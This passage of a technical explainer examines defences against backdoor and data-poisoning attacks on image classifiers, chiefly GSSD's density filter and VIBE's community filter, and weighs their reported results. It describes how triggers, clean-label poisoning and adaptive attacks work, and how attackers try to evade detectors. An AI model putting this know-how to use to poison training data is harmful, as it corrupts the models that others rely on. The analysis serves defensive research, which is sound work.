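These counts are better evidence than a plot, but they measure distance from the other nine classes, not from clean airplanes. An exceptionally typical airplane image that looked nothing like a bird or a ship would also have a very low v. The density under the airplane flow can't distinguish the two cases, because that flow was trained on the poisoned images. The two humps suggest a separate group, and the UMAP plot places that group away from the clean airplanes, so the most natural reading is that the poisoned images lie off the manifold. A flow trained only on clean airplanes would test this directly.

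The numerical evidence that clean-label poisoning displaces images in feature space thus comes from one attack on one dataset, at two poisoning rates and with one target class. The GSSD paper mentions SIG as another attack that alters images strongly but does not test it. Plots of SIG and CLBA first appeared in the VIBE paper.

Poisoned-label attacks can also be disruptive. Sabolić and colleagues ran BadNets on ImageNet-30, a set of 39,000 larger photographs in 30 classes, using an Apple logo as the trigger. Although the logo covers only about 2% of each picture, the attack counted as disruptive at poisoning rates of 10% and above, and the histogram had the same two humps. At 1% and 5%, they appear to have treated it as non-disruptive.

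If so, the position of an image depends partly on how many others carry the same trigger. This is plausible because the feature network trains on the poisoned data. At 10%, roughly three-quarters of the images labelled "acorn" carry the logo, and a network trained to tell thousands of photographs apart can use the logo to do so. Clean-label poison therefore only tends to leave the manifold, while poisoned-label poison only tends to stay on it.

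Sabolić and colleagues saw a similar outcome when they tried to evade GSSD. They assumed an attacker who knew the network's structure and training method, and designed a trigger to pull the features of poisoned images towards the centre of the target class. GSSD classified the attack as disruptive, removed all the poisoned images and reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.27%. They suggest that a trigger strong enough to move images towards the target class also makes the images resemble one another, so they may form a separate group.

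Huang and colleagues tried the opposite, designing a trigger to force poisoned images into their own cluster so that DBD would learn the backdoor. The ASR against DBD was only 1.02%. They think the trigger lost its effect because the defender's network started from different random values than the attacker's copy. They do not report where the images landed, but the result suggests an attacker has limited control over features the defender has yet to train.

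### Removing and relabelling images

Once GSSD has flagged a class, it scores each image in it by comparing the best density from another class with the density from its own:

r(z) = v(z) / p_y(z)

A clean airplane might have a density of 0.8 under the airplane flow and at most 0.04 under any other flow, giving r = 0.05. A stamped frog labelled "airplane" might have 0.2 under the airplane flow and 0.8 under the frog flow, giving r = 4. A displaced airplane might have 0.5 under the airplane flow, which has learned it, and at most 0.0001 under any other, giving r = 0.0002. Non-disruptive poison has an unusually high r and disruptive poison an unusually low one, so GSSD ranks images by r to find the first kind and by 1/r to find the second. The paper prints the inverse of this ratio, which contradicts its description of which images score high.

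GSSD sets aside the most suspicious 15% of the flagged class as poisoned. It keeps the least suspicious 30% as clean, or 15% if the poisoning is disruptive, and discards everything in between. It keeps all images from the other classes and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

For non-disruptive attacks, GSSD also relabels each image in the poisoned set with the class, other than its current one, that has the highest density. A frog image stamped with the trigger is then labelled "frog" again. GSSD trains the classifier briefly on these relabelled images, which teaches it that the trigger does not change an image's class. Against BadNets, Sabolić and colleagues found that filtering alone left the ASR at 95.9%, presumably because enough stamped images got past the filter. Training on the relabelled images then brought it down to 0.14%.

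Images in the label-consistent attack already have the right label, so relabelling would necessarily give them a wrong one. GSSD skips relabelling when it finds disruptive poisoning, so its result on this attack comes from filtering alone.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Sabolić and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 2.5% for the label-consistent attack, 1% for the two adaptive attacks (Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend) and 10% for the rest. The adaptive attacks are designed to make poisoned and clean images hard to separate in a trained model's features. ISSBA uses a different trigger for each image.

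| Attack | ACC, no defence | ASR, no defence | ACC with GSSD | ASR with GSSD | Correctly relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 94.9% | 99.33% | 92.8% | 0.06% | Not used |
| BadNets | 94.9% | 100% | 91.7% | 0.14% | 92.6% |
| Blend | 94.2% | 98.25% | 92.2% | 0.77% | 88.3% |
| WaNet | 94.3% | 98.00% | 93.7% | 1.35% | 90.3% |
| ISSBA | 94.5% | 100% | 93.9% | 0.62% | 92.6% |
| Adap-Patch | 95.2% | 80.9% | 92.4% | 0.23% | 42.1% |
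| Adap-Blend | 95.0% | 64.9% | 92.7% | 0.22% | 36.5% |

GSSD almost eliminated the label-consistent backdoor but lowered ACC by 2.1 percentage points. Much of that drop may come from discarding so many airplane images. GSSD keeps 15% of the class, or 750 images, so it discards at least 3,000 of the 3,750 clean ones. VIBE's community filter removes only a single distant group, so it discards less of the class.

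The low ASR is not strong evidence for displacement by itself. DBD does not search for displaced images, yet it had an ASR of 0.01% and an ACC of 89.7% against the same attack in the same comparison. Keeping only 750 airplanes would also weaken the attack considerably, even if the ranking were poor. But a random 15% of the class would contain about 188 poisoned images, and Turner and colleagues planted working backdoors with 75. The ranking must therefore have removed most of the poisoned images that a random selection would have kept.

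GSSD could still detect images from the adaptive attacks, because their self-supervised features stayed in dense regions of their original classes. But it restored the correct label to fewer than half of them. On Adap-Blend, three of the four competing defences resulted in a higher ASR than no defence.

GSSD is weakest against small attacks. When BadNets altered only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, GSSD failed to flag the target class and the attack success rate stayed at 99.06%. DBD held it to 2.45%. The test for disruptive poisoning can also miss small attacks, because a 5% threshold requires more than 250 displaced images in a CIFAR-10 class. It would miss the 75-image attacks of Turner and colleagues, which poison 1.5% of a class. A 1% threshold might catch them, and it raised no false alarms in the label-consistent tests, but those tests all used at least 325 poisoned images.

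## How does the community filter find and remove poisoned images?

GSSD models one class at a time and discards most of any class it flags. VIBE's preprocessing step, the community filter, groups all the training images at once and deletes at most one group. In the algorithm that Sabolić and colleagues give, it has five steps:

1. Train a feature network on the poisoned images without labels, then compute a feature vector for every image.
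2. Link each image to its k = 50 nearest neighbours.
3. Split the resulting graph into K + 1 communities, where K is the number of classes.
4. Compute each community's average distance to the other communities.
5. Find the community with the largest average. If that average exceeds a threshold, δ = 0.275, delete every image in the community. Otherwise keep the whole dataset.

For CIFAR-10, step 3 produces 11 communities. Ideally, ten correspond to the classes and the eleventh contains the poisoned images. The filter can still work if the communities do not match the classes, for example if cats and dogs end up together and airplanes split in two, as long as the poisoned images have a community to themselves.

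### From images to a graph

In their main experiments, Sabolić and colleagues train a ResNet-18 with All4One, a contrastive method that also uses each image's neighbours. The filter deletes images only after this training, and the published procedure does not retrain the feature network from scratch afterwards. Because the deleted images have already influenced its weights, the network may remain somewhat sensitive to the trigger.

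With k = 50, the graph for CIFAR-10 has at most 2.5 million links. The links do not record the width of the gap around an isolated group, so step 4 has to use distances in feature space again.

The choice of k also sets a minimum size for an isolated group. With k = 50, each image in a group of 50 poisoned images has only 49 others to link to, so at least one of its 50 links must lead to a clean image. The 1,250 poisoned images in the VIBE tests are well above this minimum.

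### What the Leiden algorithm optimises

To split the graph, the filter uses the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, developed for finding communities in large networks. The algorithm searches for a division that scores well on a quality function. The best-known such function is modularity, which compares the links inside each community with the number expected by chance:

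Q = Σ [ L_c / m − γ (D_c / 2m)² ], summed over all communities c

Here m is the total number of links, L_c is the number inside community c, and D_c is the number of link ends at that community's points. Each link has two ends, so there are 2m ends. The paper's formula agrees with this one only if each link inside a community is counted twice. The algorithm divides the graph into more communities when the resolution parameter γ is higher.

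Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total. Each triangle contains three of those links and seven of the 14 link ends, so with γ = 1 it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179. Treating the triangles as two communities therefore scores 0.357, while putting all six points in one community scores 1 − 1 = 0.

The same formula shows when a poisoned group would merge with clean images. Merging communities a and b raises the score if

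L_ab / D_a > γ · D_b / 2m

where L_ab is the number of links between them. The left side is the share of a's link ends that connect to b, and the right side is γ times b's share of all link ends. Suppose a contains 1,250 poisoned airplanes and b the other 3,750 airplanes, and every image has about the same number of links. Then b has 7.5% of all link ends. With γ = 1, merging improves the score once more than 7.5% of the link ends at poisoned images connect to clean airplanes. With γ = 4, the figure is 30%. If there are no such links at all, merging never improves the score.

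Maximizing modularity can thus merge a small community into a larger one even when most of the small community's links are internal. Traag and colleagues call this well-known problem the resolution limit. Raising γ helps, but it also makes the algorithm more likely to split ordinary classes. Since the filter allows only K + 1 communities, a natural division within a class, such as between airplanes in the sky and airplanes on runways, could use up the extra community.

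Traag and colleagues also describe the Constant Potts Model, a quality function that avoids the resolution limit:

H = Σ [ L_c − γ · n_c (n_c − 1) / 2 ], summed over all communities c

where n_c is the number of points in community c. In this model γ is a density threshold. Communities should contain at least a share γ of their possible internal links, and the density of links between communities should be lower. In a graph with k = 50, a community of 5,000 images can have at most about 2% of its possible links, while one of 1,250 can have about 8%. A value of γ low enough to keep a whole class together would therefore usually keep a compact poisoned group together too. The VIBE paper does not state which quality function the filter uses.

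Finding the best possible division is impractical for a large graph, so the Leiden algorithm improves a division gradually. It starts with every point in its own community and repeats three phases:

- **Moving.** It takes the points in random order and moves each to the community that raises the score most, if any does. After a move, it checks the point's neighbours again.
- **Refining.** Within each community, it starts again from single points and merges them into well-connected pieces. It chooses randomly among the merges that raise the score, favouring larger gains.
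- **Aggregating.** It treats each piece as a single point and starts the next round on this smaller graph.

The older Louvain algorithm has no refining phase, so it can leave a community in disconnected parts. Suppose one community contains a poisoned group and the clean airplanes, linked only by one unusual image. If Louvain moves that image to another community, the poisoned group and the airplanes can stay together with no link between them. In experiments, Traag and colleagues found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. They prove that the Leiden algorithm's communities are always connected, which prevents this error, but a poisoned group with enough links to clean airplanes can still merge with them.

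### Getting exactly K + 1 communities

The Leiden algorithm does not normally take the number of communities as an input. In leidenalg, a software package from the algorithm's developers, users can instead set the resolution, γ, the number of iterations and the maximum community size. One way to get 11 communities is to adjust γ until the algorithm finds 11. The package has a routine that scans a range of γ values and returns the division found at each. The scan is practical because, according to the package's documentation, a division that is optimal at two values of γ is also optimal at every value between them.

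Sabolić and colleagues write that the filter discovers K + 1 communities but don't explain how they set that number. Anyone reproducing the filter would have to look for it in their published code.

The detail matters because some numbers may be unreachable. For the two joined triangles, the division with the highest modularity changes with γ as follows:

| Resolution γ | Number of communities |
|---|---|
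| Below 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.29 to 2.33 | 2 |
| 2.33 to 3.5 | 4 |
| Above 3.5 | 6 |

A filter for two classes needs three communities, but the number jumps from two to four because the identical triangles split at the same value of γ. A graph of real photographs has no such symmetry, so jumps should be less of a problem. The number could still jump from 10 to 12, though, and the defender would then need an extra rule, such as merging the two closest communities. That rule could affect which images the filter deletes.

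By default, leidenalg uses a new random seed for each run, so two runs on the same graph can give different communities. A poisoned group with few outside links should appear in most runs, while a split within an ordinary class is likely to be less stable. Running the algorithm several times would help a defender tell the two apart.

### Measuring the distance

The threshold of 0.275 is hard to interpret because the VIBE paper does not specify how the filter measures distance, and a defender who chose the wrong measure would apply a very different test. VIBE's classifier scales every feature vector to length 1. If the filter does the same, a straight-line distance of 0.275 between two vectors corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Under cosine distance, another common measure equal to 1 minus the cosine of the angle, 0.275 corresponds to about 44 degrees.

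The method of averaging matters too. The algorithm's description refers to an "average pairwise distance", which most naturally means an average over pairs of images from different communities. An alternative would be to measure between the communities' centres. For squared straight-line distances, the two are related by

average over pairs = (distance between centres)² + spread of a + spread of b

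where the spread is a community's average squared distance from its own centre. Averaging over pairs therefore makes a loose collection of odd but clean images look more distant than a compact group with the same centre.

### An example with two classes

Suppose a dataset has two classes, A and B, so the filter looks for three communities. In the first case, an attacker has added a poisoned group P. In the second, there is no poison, and the algorithm splits class A into A1 and A2 to reach three. All the distances are invented.

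| Case | Community | Distances to the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With poison | A | 0.20 to B, 0.36 to P | 0.28 |
| With poison | B | 0.20 to A, 0.34 to P | 0.27 |
| With poison | P | 0.36 to A, 0.34 to B | **0.35** |
| Without poison | A1 | 0.08 to A2, 0.20 to B | 0.14 |
| Without poison | A2 | 0.08 to A1, 0.22 to B | 0.15 |
| Without poison | B | 0.20 to A1, 0.22 to A2 | **0.21** |

With poison, P has the largest average distance, 0.35, which is above the threshold of 0.275, so the filter deletes it. Class A's average of 0.28 is also above the threshold, but the filter keeps A because it can delete only the most distant community. A's average is this high largely because P is one of just two communities in it. With ten classes, P would raise each class's average much less. If the classes were all 0.20 apart and P were 0.35 from each, every class would average (9 × 0.20 + 0.35)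 / 10 = 0.215.

Some community always has the largest average distance, so being the most distant is not evidence of poisoning by itself. Without poison, the most distant community is B, an ordinary class. Its average of 0.21 is below the threshold of δ = 0.275, so the filter keeps everything, but with δ = 0.20 it would delete the whole class.

Sabolić and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 without clean-label poison, the extra community was the most distant one and consisted of "a fistful of outlier samples", close enough to the manifold for the filter to keep. They argue that a badly chosen δ may remove some clean images but typically does not affect how well the model generalises. This is plausible when the removed community is a handful of outliers, but if it is a whole class, the model would have almost no examples from which to learn that class.

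Sabolić and colleagues chose k and δ in early validation experiments and then kept them fixed. They also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 on CIFAR-10 poisoned with BadNets, and both ACC and ASR stayed within 0.1 percentage points of their original values. But BadNets is a poisoned-label attack, so the filter has no displaced group to find. The test is therefore evidence that the filter does little harm in this range of thresholds, but it does not show how precisely δ must be set to catch clean-label poison.

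### Why the filter does not use labels

The filter uses the labels only to determine the number of classes, K, because a clean-label attack cannot be detected from its labels, which are correct. Unlike GSSD, it does not need to identify the target class first, so it avoids GSSD's requirement that at least 5% of a class be displaced.

Ignoring the labels discards some useful information. If an attacker poisons a quarter of the airplanes, the displaced community should consist almost entirely of images labelled "airplane" but contain only about a quarter of all images with that label. A community that corresponds to an ordinary class would contain most of the images with its label. The published filter doesn't check what share of a label's images a community contains, but a defender could do so before deleting anything, which would protect class B in the example even if δ were too low.

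Poisoned-label images usually pass through the filter, because a frog image with a trigger stamped on it stays near other frog images and joins their community. Sabolić and colleagues choose to keep such images because they can still be useful for training. At a poisoning rate of 10%, deleting them all would discard 5,000 otherwise good images. Only their labels need correcting, which the rest of VIBE does.

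### What VIBE does with the remaining images

VIBE treats the label supplied with an image as an unreliable clue to a hidden clean label. Writing x for the image, y for the supplied label and l for the clean one, the model is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | l, x) · p(l | x), summed over all classes l

The factor p(l | x) is the classifier the defender wants. The factor p(y | l, x) describes how supplied labels relate to clean ones, including any false labelling by an attacker. Because the clean labels are unknown, Sabolić and colleagues train both factors by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and updating the model. EM can converge to a poor solution from a bad starting point. The self-supervised network provides a good one, so the same pretraining is used for both the filter and the classifier.

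In the estimation step, VIBE computes the product p(y | l, x) · p(l | x) for each image and each possible clean label. Consider a stamped frog that the attacker has labelled "airplane". Suppose the classifier gives it a probability of 0.90 of being a frog and 0.05 of being an airplane. With a tenth of the dataset poisoned, about 11% of frogs carry the false label, while real airplanes nearly always carry the label "airplane". The products are then

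- frog: 0.11 × 0.90 = 0.099
- airplane: 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.050

"Frog" is the better explanation, even though the supplied label is "airplane".

VIBE does not choose each image's label separately. It solves an optimal transport problem, which here means distributing all N images among the classes so that each class receives its expected share. If P_il is the product for image i and class l, VIBE finds the table Q that maximises

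Σ Q_il · ln P_il + H(Q) / λ

where each row of Q adds up to 1/N and each column adds up to the expected share of its class, which the model also learns. H(Q) is the table's entropy, which is higher when the assignments are less certain. The solution has the form

Q_il = u_i · P_il^λ · v_l

and a standard method, the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, finds the factors u and v by rescaling the rows and columns in turn. With λ = 25, small differences between the products become very large. Before the column scaling, the stamped frog's weight for "frog" is more than 20 million times its weight for "airplane". The column totals then prevent a single class from absorbing most of the dataset. Even with the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, this step takes only 36.5 seconds.

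Each row of Q, rescaled to add up to 1, serves as a pseudolabel, or estimated clean label. For the next 1,000 training iterations, VIBE trains the classifier to predict the pseudolabels and the other part of the model to predict the supplied labels. It then re-estimates the pseudolabels and repeats the process, for 30,000 iterations in total. The stamped frog is now treated as a frog, as it is after GSSD's relabelling. Sabolić and colleagues report that the pseudolabels match 99% of the clean labels on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

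A simpler version of VIBE replaces p(y | l, x) with p(y | l), a table of how often images of each class receive each label. The defender can read the attacker's relabelling pattern from this table. When Sabolić and colleagues used a version of BadNets that relabels images in every class, the recovered table resembled the true pattern.

Correcting labels cannot stop a clean-label attack, because the labels are already right. Training on a correctly labelled but poisoned airplane image still teaches the model to associate the trigger with the airplane class. VIBE therefore depends on the filter to remove such images beforehand. This dependence is clearest against CLBA, where the filter lowers the ASR from 89.3% to 14.1%.

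## How much protection does the filter give?

The clearest evidence comes from an ablation in which Sabolić and colleagues trained VIBE with and without the community filter on the same kinds of poisoned data. The filter lowered the ASR of all three clean-label attacks they tried, but none fell to zero. The ASR dropped by 8 percentage points for the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, 30 for SIG and 75 for CLBA.

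The tests used CIFAR-10, with airplane as the target class and VIBE's usual ResNet-18 and All4One pretraining. Sabolić and colleagues say they poison 2.5% of the data in clean-label attacks, or 1,250 airplanes. That rate presumably applies to SIG and CLBA as well as the label-consistent attack, but the paper gives no settings for either, such as SIG's stripe height or CLBA's noise limit.

The tested version of CLBA may be weaker than the original. It reached an ASR of 80.0% on an undefended network, while Yu and colleagues reported 93% after altering only 1% of the images. By VIBE's argument, a weaker alteration should be harder to filter, so anyone repeating the test would need to know the settings.

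### With and without the filter

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, VIBE without filter | ASR, VIBE with filter | ACC without filter | ACC with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 99.9% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| SIG | 98.0% | 45.0% | 14.7% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| CLBA | 80.0% | 89.3% | 14.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| BadNets | 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.5% | 94.4% |

CLBA is the best test of the filter because the rest of VIBE does nothing to stop it. VIBE without the filter had an ASR nine points higher than the undefended network, though that gap could be chance variation between runs. SIG is the next best test because the rest of VIBE only roughly halves its ASR. The filter then removes two-thirds of what is left.

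The label-consistent attack provides much less evidence about the filter, because the rest of the method accounted for 86 of the 94 points by which VIBE lowered the attack's ASR. Correcting labels can't explain those 86 points, but the self-supervised pretraining probably does. If the pretrained network still recognises the altered airplane, the classifier can learn to predict its label with little reliance on the trigger.

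A test with a frozen network fits this explanation. Sabolić and colleagues took DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels on other data, and left its weights unchanged. They then fitted a logistic regression to its features for the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with no defence. The label-consistent attack reached an ASR of 0.2%. CLIP, a network that matches images to written descriptions, also had an ASR of 0.2% without training on the poisoned images, so this is about the rate to expect with no backdoor.

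VIBE scored 0.1% on the same DINOv2 features, but there was almost no attack effect for it to remove. Frozen features do not stop every attack. Blend, a poisoned-label attack, still succeeded 17.8% of the time against the same logistic regression. SIG and CLBA would have been a more useful test, but the paper has no DINOv2 results for them.

On BadNets, where it should delete nothing, the filter made no difference to the ASR and cost 0.1 points of ACC.

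The largest drop in accuracy in the ablation was 1.5 points, for SIG, or about 150 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. If all of those were airplanes, the model would misclassify an extra 15% of the 1,000 test airplanes, which would suggest the filter had deleted many clean airplanes along with the poisoned ones. Accuracy for each class would show whether the mistakes were concentrated in airplanes, but Sabolić and colleagues give only the overall figure. An undefended network is still slightly less accurate under SIG, at 92.3%.

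For the label-consistent attack, the filter's reduction in ACC is less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports an ACC of 94.3% for VIBE with the filter in its ablation, but 93.3% and 93.0% in two other comparisons. Depending on which figure is right, the filter lowered ACC by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

### Why some of the backdoor survives

At an ASR of 14.1%, the model would still classify about 1,270 of the 9,000 test images from other classes as airplanes if they carried CLBA's trigger. The highest ASR in VIBE's eight main CIFAR-10 tests, seven of which used poisoned labels, was 9.0%. VIBE's results on SIG and CLBA suggest that clean-label attacks are harder to defend against, although Sabolić and colleagues write in a footnote that they are "much easier to defend from".

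The simplest explanation is that the filter missed some of the poison. Turner and colleagues planted working backdoors with 75 images, so missing only 6% of 1,250 poisoned images could be enough to plant one. Any sensitivity to the trigger left over from pretraining could also contribute.

For CLBA, part of the remaining ASR may not come from a backdoor. Its overlay contains adversarial noise, so even a clean network will misclassify some triggered images. If a clean network misclassified all of them and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label about 11% as airplanes. Running the triggered test images through a network trained on clean data would show how much of the 14.1% this effect accounts for. The same effect is unlikely to explain SIG's remaining ASR, because two other defences reduced it to about 1%.

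The final ASR doesn't show what share of poisoned images the filter catches, which would help to separate these explanations. The closest evidence is a detection test on the label-consistent attack, in which Sabolić and colleagues used VIBE to flag suspicious images. It flagged 100% of the poisoned images and 2% of the clean ones, or about 975 false alarms. Three existing detectors caught 94–99% of the poisoned images but wrongly flagged 13–18% of the clean ones, or between 6,300 and 8,800 images.

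These figures combine the filter with VIBE's pseudolabels, so they don't show what the filter caught alone. They also make the remaining 6.0% harder to explain, because at most six poisoned images went undetected, allowing for rounding, and Turner and colleagues needed 75. Either some images flagged by the pseudolabels stayed in the training set, or the pretrained network had already become sensitive to the trigger. A defender could find out which by deleting every poisoned image by hand, keeping the pretrained network and measuring the ASR again. There are no detection figures for SIG or CLBA, the two attacks where the filter matters most.

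The experiments also don't show how much room for error the threshold δ leaves under a clean-label attack. The tests of δ and six other settings all used BadNets, and none varied k. A defender needs to know the average distance of the poisoned community under each clean-label attack, and that of the most distant clean community. If those distances were 0.60 and 0.20, almost any sensible threshold would work, but if they were 0.29 and 0.26, a different dataset or feature network could easily make the filter fail.

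### Two attacks at once, and an attack without a trigger

Sabolić and colleagues also planted BadNets and the label-consistent attack in the same copy of CIFAR-10. DBD, the defence of Huang and colleagues, had almost eliminated each attack on its own, with an ASR of 1.0% for BadNets and 0.0% for the label-consistent attack. It failed when the two were combined, with ASRs of 99.7% and 99.8%, and its ACC fell to 79.1%. VIBE reduced the ASRs of the combined attacks to 1.8% and 2.2%, with an ACC of 93.5%.

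This is a good result for VIBE as a whole, and the test is realistic because two attackers could poison the same data. But it is weak evidence for the filter, because VIBE mostly defeats the clean-label attack in this pair without filtering. The label-consistent attack even had a lower ASR in this test than the 6.0% it reached alone. Sabolić and colleagues don't explain this drop or report a run without the filter. Combining BadNets with CLBA would have been a more demanding test.

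The Witches' Brew attack uses no trigger. The attacker slightly alters training images so that training on them pushes the model towards misclassifying one particular test image. VIBE lowered the attack's success rate from 50% to 0%.

Sabolić and colleagues call this "complete robustness", but they don't say how many attacks they ran. The number matters because each attempt either succeeds or fails on a single image. A defence that let through one attack in four would still block all ten in a run of ten about 6% of the time. Without an ablation, we also can't tell whether the filter removed the altered images or the pretraining made them harmless.

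### Against other defences

Sabolić and colleagues compared VIBE with DBD and three other defences that work during training:

- **ABL** (Anti-Backdoor Learning) looks for images that the network learns unusually fast, then trains the network to forget them.
- **CBD** (Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense) deliberately trains one network to absorb the backdoor, then uses it to keep a second network clean.
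- **ASD** (Adaptive Splitting Defense) repeatedly divides the data into clean and suspicious parts, and ignores the labels of the suspicious part.

The averages below are recalculated from the individual results.

| Defence | ASR, label-consistent | ASR, SIG | ASR, CLBA | Average ASR | Average ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 98.0% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| ABL | 1.3% | 0.1% | 93.4% | 31.6% | 84.3% |
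| DBD | 0.0% | 100% | 87.6% | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| CBD | 24.7% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 21.2% | 91.4% |
| ASD | 0.9% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 33.3% | 93.2% |
| VIBE | 6.0% | 14.7% | 14.1% | 11.6% | 93.4% |

The paper's printed average ASR for CBD, 12.9%, is too low. It is exactly the average of CBD's first two results, so the calculation probably left out the third, CLBA. With all three included, the lead of VIBE, whose printed average is 11.4%, grows from 1.5 points to 9.6. The printed average for no defence, 90.0%, is also too low.

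VIBE's lead depends on CLBA. On the other two attacks, the average ASR is 0.7% for ABL, 1.0% for ASD and 10.4% for VIBE. On SIG, ASD has both a lower ASR than VIBE and a higher ACC (93.4% against 92.7%).

A defender doesn't usually know which attack to expect, so the worst result matters more than the average. VIBE's worst result is 14.7%, CBD's is 37.8%, and the other three each have at least one result above 93%. On these figures VIBE is the safest choice, although three attacks are a small sample for judging a worst case.

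Sabolić and colleagues found ABL very sensitive to one setting, so they tried four values against each attack and kept the one with the lowest ASR. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too optimistic, since a real defender would not have that help. ABL's failure against CLBA is more striking given this tuning, but its 0.1% ASR on SIG is probably better than a defender could expect.

The comparison also leaves out GSSD, an older method that held the label-consistent attack to a 0.06% success rate with an ACC of 92.8%. VIBE's main experiment, with the same poisoning rate, noise limit and style of trigger, gives 6.0% and 93.0%. GSSD therefore removed this backdoor far more thoroughly for almost the same accuracy. There are no published GSSD results for SIG or CLBA.

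### What other researchers have found

There seems to be no independent test of VIBE on clean-label attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares ten existing defences on attacks that include SIG, the label-consistent attack and Narcissus, but VIBE is not among the ten.

Other researchers have tested VIBE's competitors, and their results differ widely from those of Sabolić and colleagues. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) reports results for several of them on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds each. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers an overlapping set. Both teams poisoned half of the airplane images, twice as many as in the VIBE tests. Sabolić and colleagues also ran a fifth competitor, VAB (Victim and Beneficiary),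 on the label-consistent attack but not on the other two.

| Attack | Defence | ASR, Sabolić and colleagues | ASR, Zhao and Wressnegger | ASR, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | ABL | 1.3% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Label-consistent | DBD | 0.0% | 3.9% | 98.3% |
| Label-consistent | CBD | 24.7% | 14.7% | – |
| Label-consistent | ASD | 0.9% | – | 9.8% |
| Label-consistent | VAB | 16.6% | 1.1% | – |
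| SIG | ABL | 0.1% | – | 0.4% |
| SIG | DBD | 100% | – | 97.5% |
| SIG | ASD | 1.0% | – | 99.5% |

The studies agree on ABL and on DBD's failure against SIG. They disagree completely about ASD on SIG and about DBD on the label-consistent attack. The higher poisoning rate can't fully explain the DBD result, because Zhao and Wressnegger also used that rate and got 3.9%. Differences in code, network or attack settings are more likely explanations.

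How VIBE compares with other defences depends on which of the conflicting results are right. Its 14.7% against SIG looks much better if ASD really fails against that attack, but its 6.0% against the label-consistent attack looks worse if VAB really limits that attack to 1.1%. The ablation is more trustworthy than the ranking because the same team tested two versions of one method.

Results can also vary widely by chance between runs. Zhao and Wressnegger report that CBD's ASR on the label-consistent attack had a mean of 14.7% and a standard deviation of 32.9 points. With five runs, this is possible only if four ended close to zero and the fifth at about 74%. A researcher who ran CBD once could therefore have reported either a near-perfect defence or a failure.

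VIBE's label-consistent result is an average of three runs, which Sabolić and colleagues say varied very little. They don't say how many runs produced the SIG and CLBA figures. A community filter either isolates the poisoned group or merges it with clean images, so it could well behave like CBD, working in most runs and failing badly in a few, and an average of 14% could hide those failures.

These problems are common in the field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that few considered clean-label attacks. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most had settings chosen by experiment, with no clear method for choosing them in a new situation. When Abad and colleagues ran several defences at their default settings on three datasets, the ASR against most of them varied considerably between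 datasets.

VIBE's evaluation is broader than many of these. It includes clean-label attacks and the full ImageNet dataset but doesn't test them together, so the evidence for the filter comes from CIFAR-10 alone. This gap is partly hard to avoid. Each class in CIFAR-100 has 500 images, 1% of the training set, so an attacker would have to change labels or use several target classes to poison 2.5% of the data. The attacks may also stop working. Zhao and Wressnegger dropped the label-consistent attack from their tests on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, because it was ineffective there.

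## Do other measures of the manifold find the same signal?

The community filter looks for images that lie far from every natural group. Several other detectors also rely on the geometry of feature space, but they look for different things. Suppose an image has the label "airplane", and each class has its own sheet of the manifold. Two distances then matter:

- a = the distance from the image's features to the airplane sheet
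- b = the distance from the image's features to the nearest sheet of any other class

The off-manifold distance is the smaller of a and b, so it is large only when both are large. An image with a large a and a small b is on the manifold, but in a part that belongs to another class. A detector built for one of these cases can miss the other.

### Neighbours with the wrong label

An early detector, Deep k-NN, targets images with a large a and a small b. Such images come from feature-collision and related attacks, which target one chosen image and need no trigger. If the attacker wants a model to label a particular frog "ship", each altered ship x in a feature-collision attack solves

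minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − s‖²

where φ computes features, t is the frog, s is the original ship and β sets how closely x must resemble s. In a convex-polytope attack, the attacker places several ships around the frog, so that the frog's features are a weighted average of theirs.

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and delete the image if its label is not the most common one among them. An altered ship whose neighbours are mostly frogs is therefore deleted. If the attacker has planted n poisoned images, k should be more than 2n, because the poisoned images then cannot make up a majority of any neighbourhood. The method needs no verified images, but it needs a network that already computes good features. In both tests, Peri and colleagues used one trained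 on clean data.

Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images (16 attacks with 50 images each) and all 510 convex-polytope images (102 attacks with five each), and every attack then failed. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images in the feature-collision tests and 4.3% in the convex-polytope tests. A simpler rule, which deleted the images farthest from their class average, removed 509 of the 510 convex-polytope images but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision images.

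A later attack, Bullseye Polytope, makes the average of the altered ships' features match the frog's. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) found that, of the Bullseye Polytope attacks that succeeded with no defence, 66% also succeeded against Deep k-NN when averaged over four networks, and 96% did on ResNet-18.

Much of this failure may come from the number of poisoned images. De Gaspari and colleagues let the attacker poison 70 of the 500 images in a fine-tuning set (14%), although each class has only 50. The altered ships around the chosen frog could therefore outnumber all the frogs in the set, and then no value of k would make "frog" the most common label among its neighbours. With fewer poisoned images, Deep k-NN generally worked.

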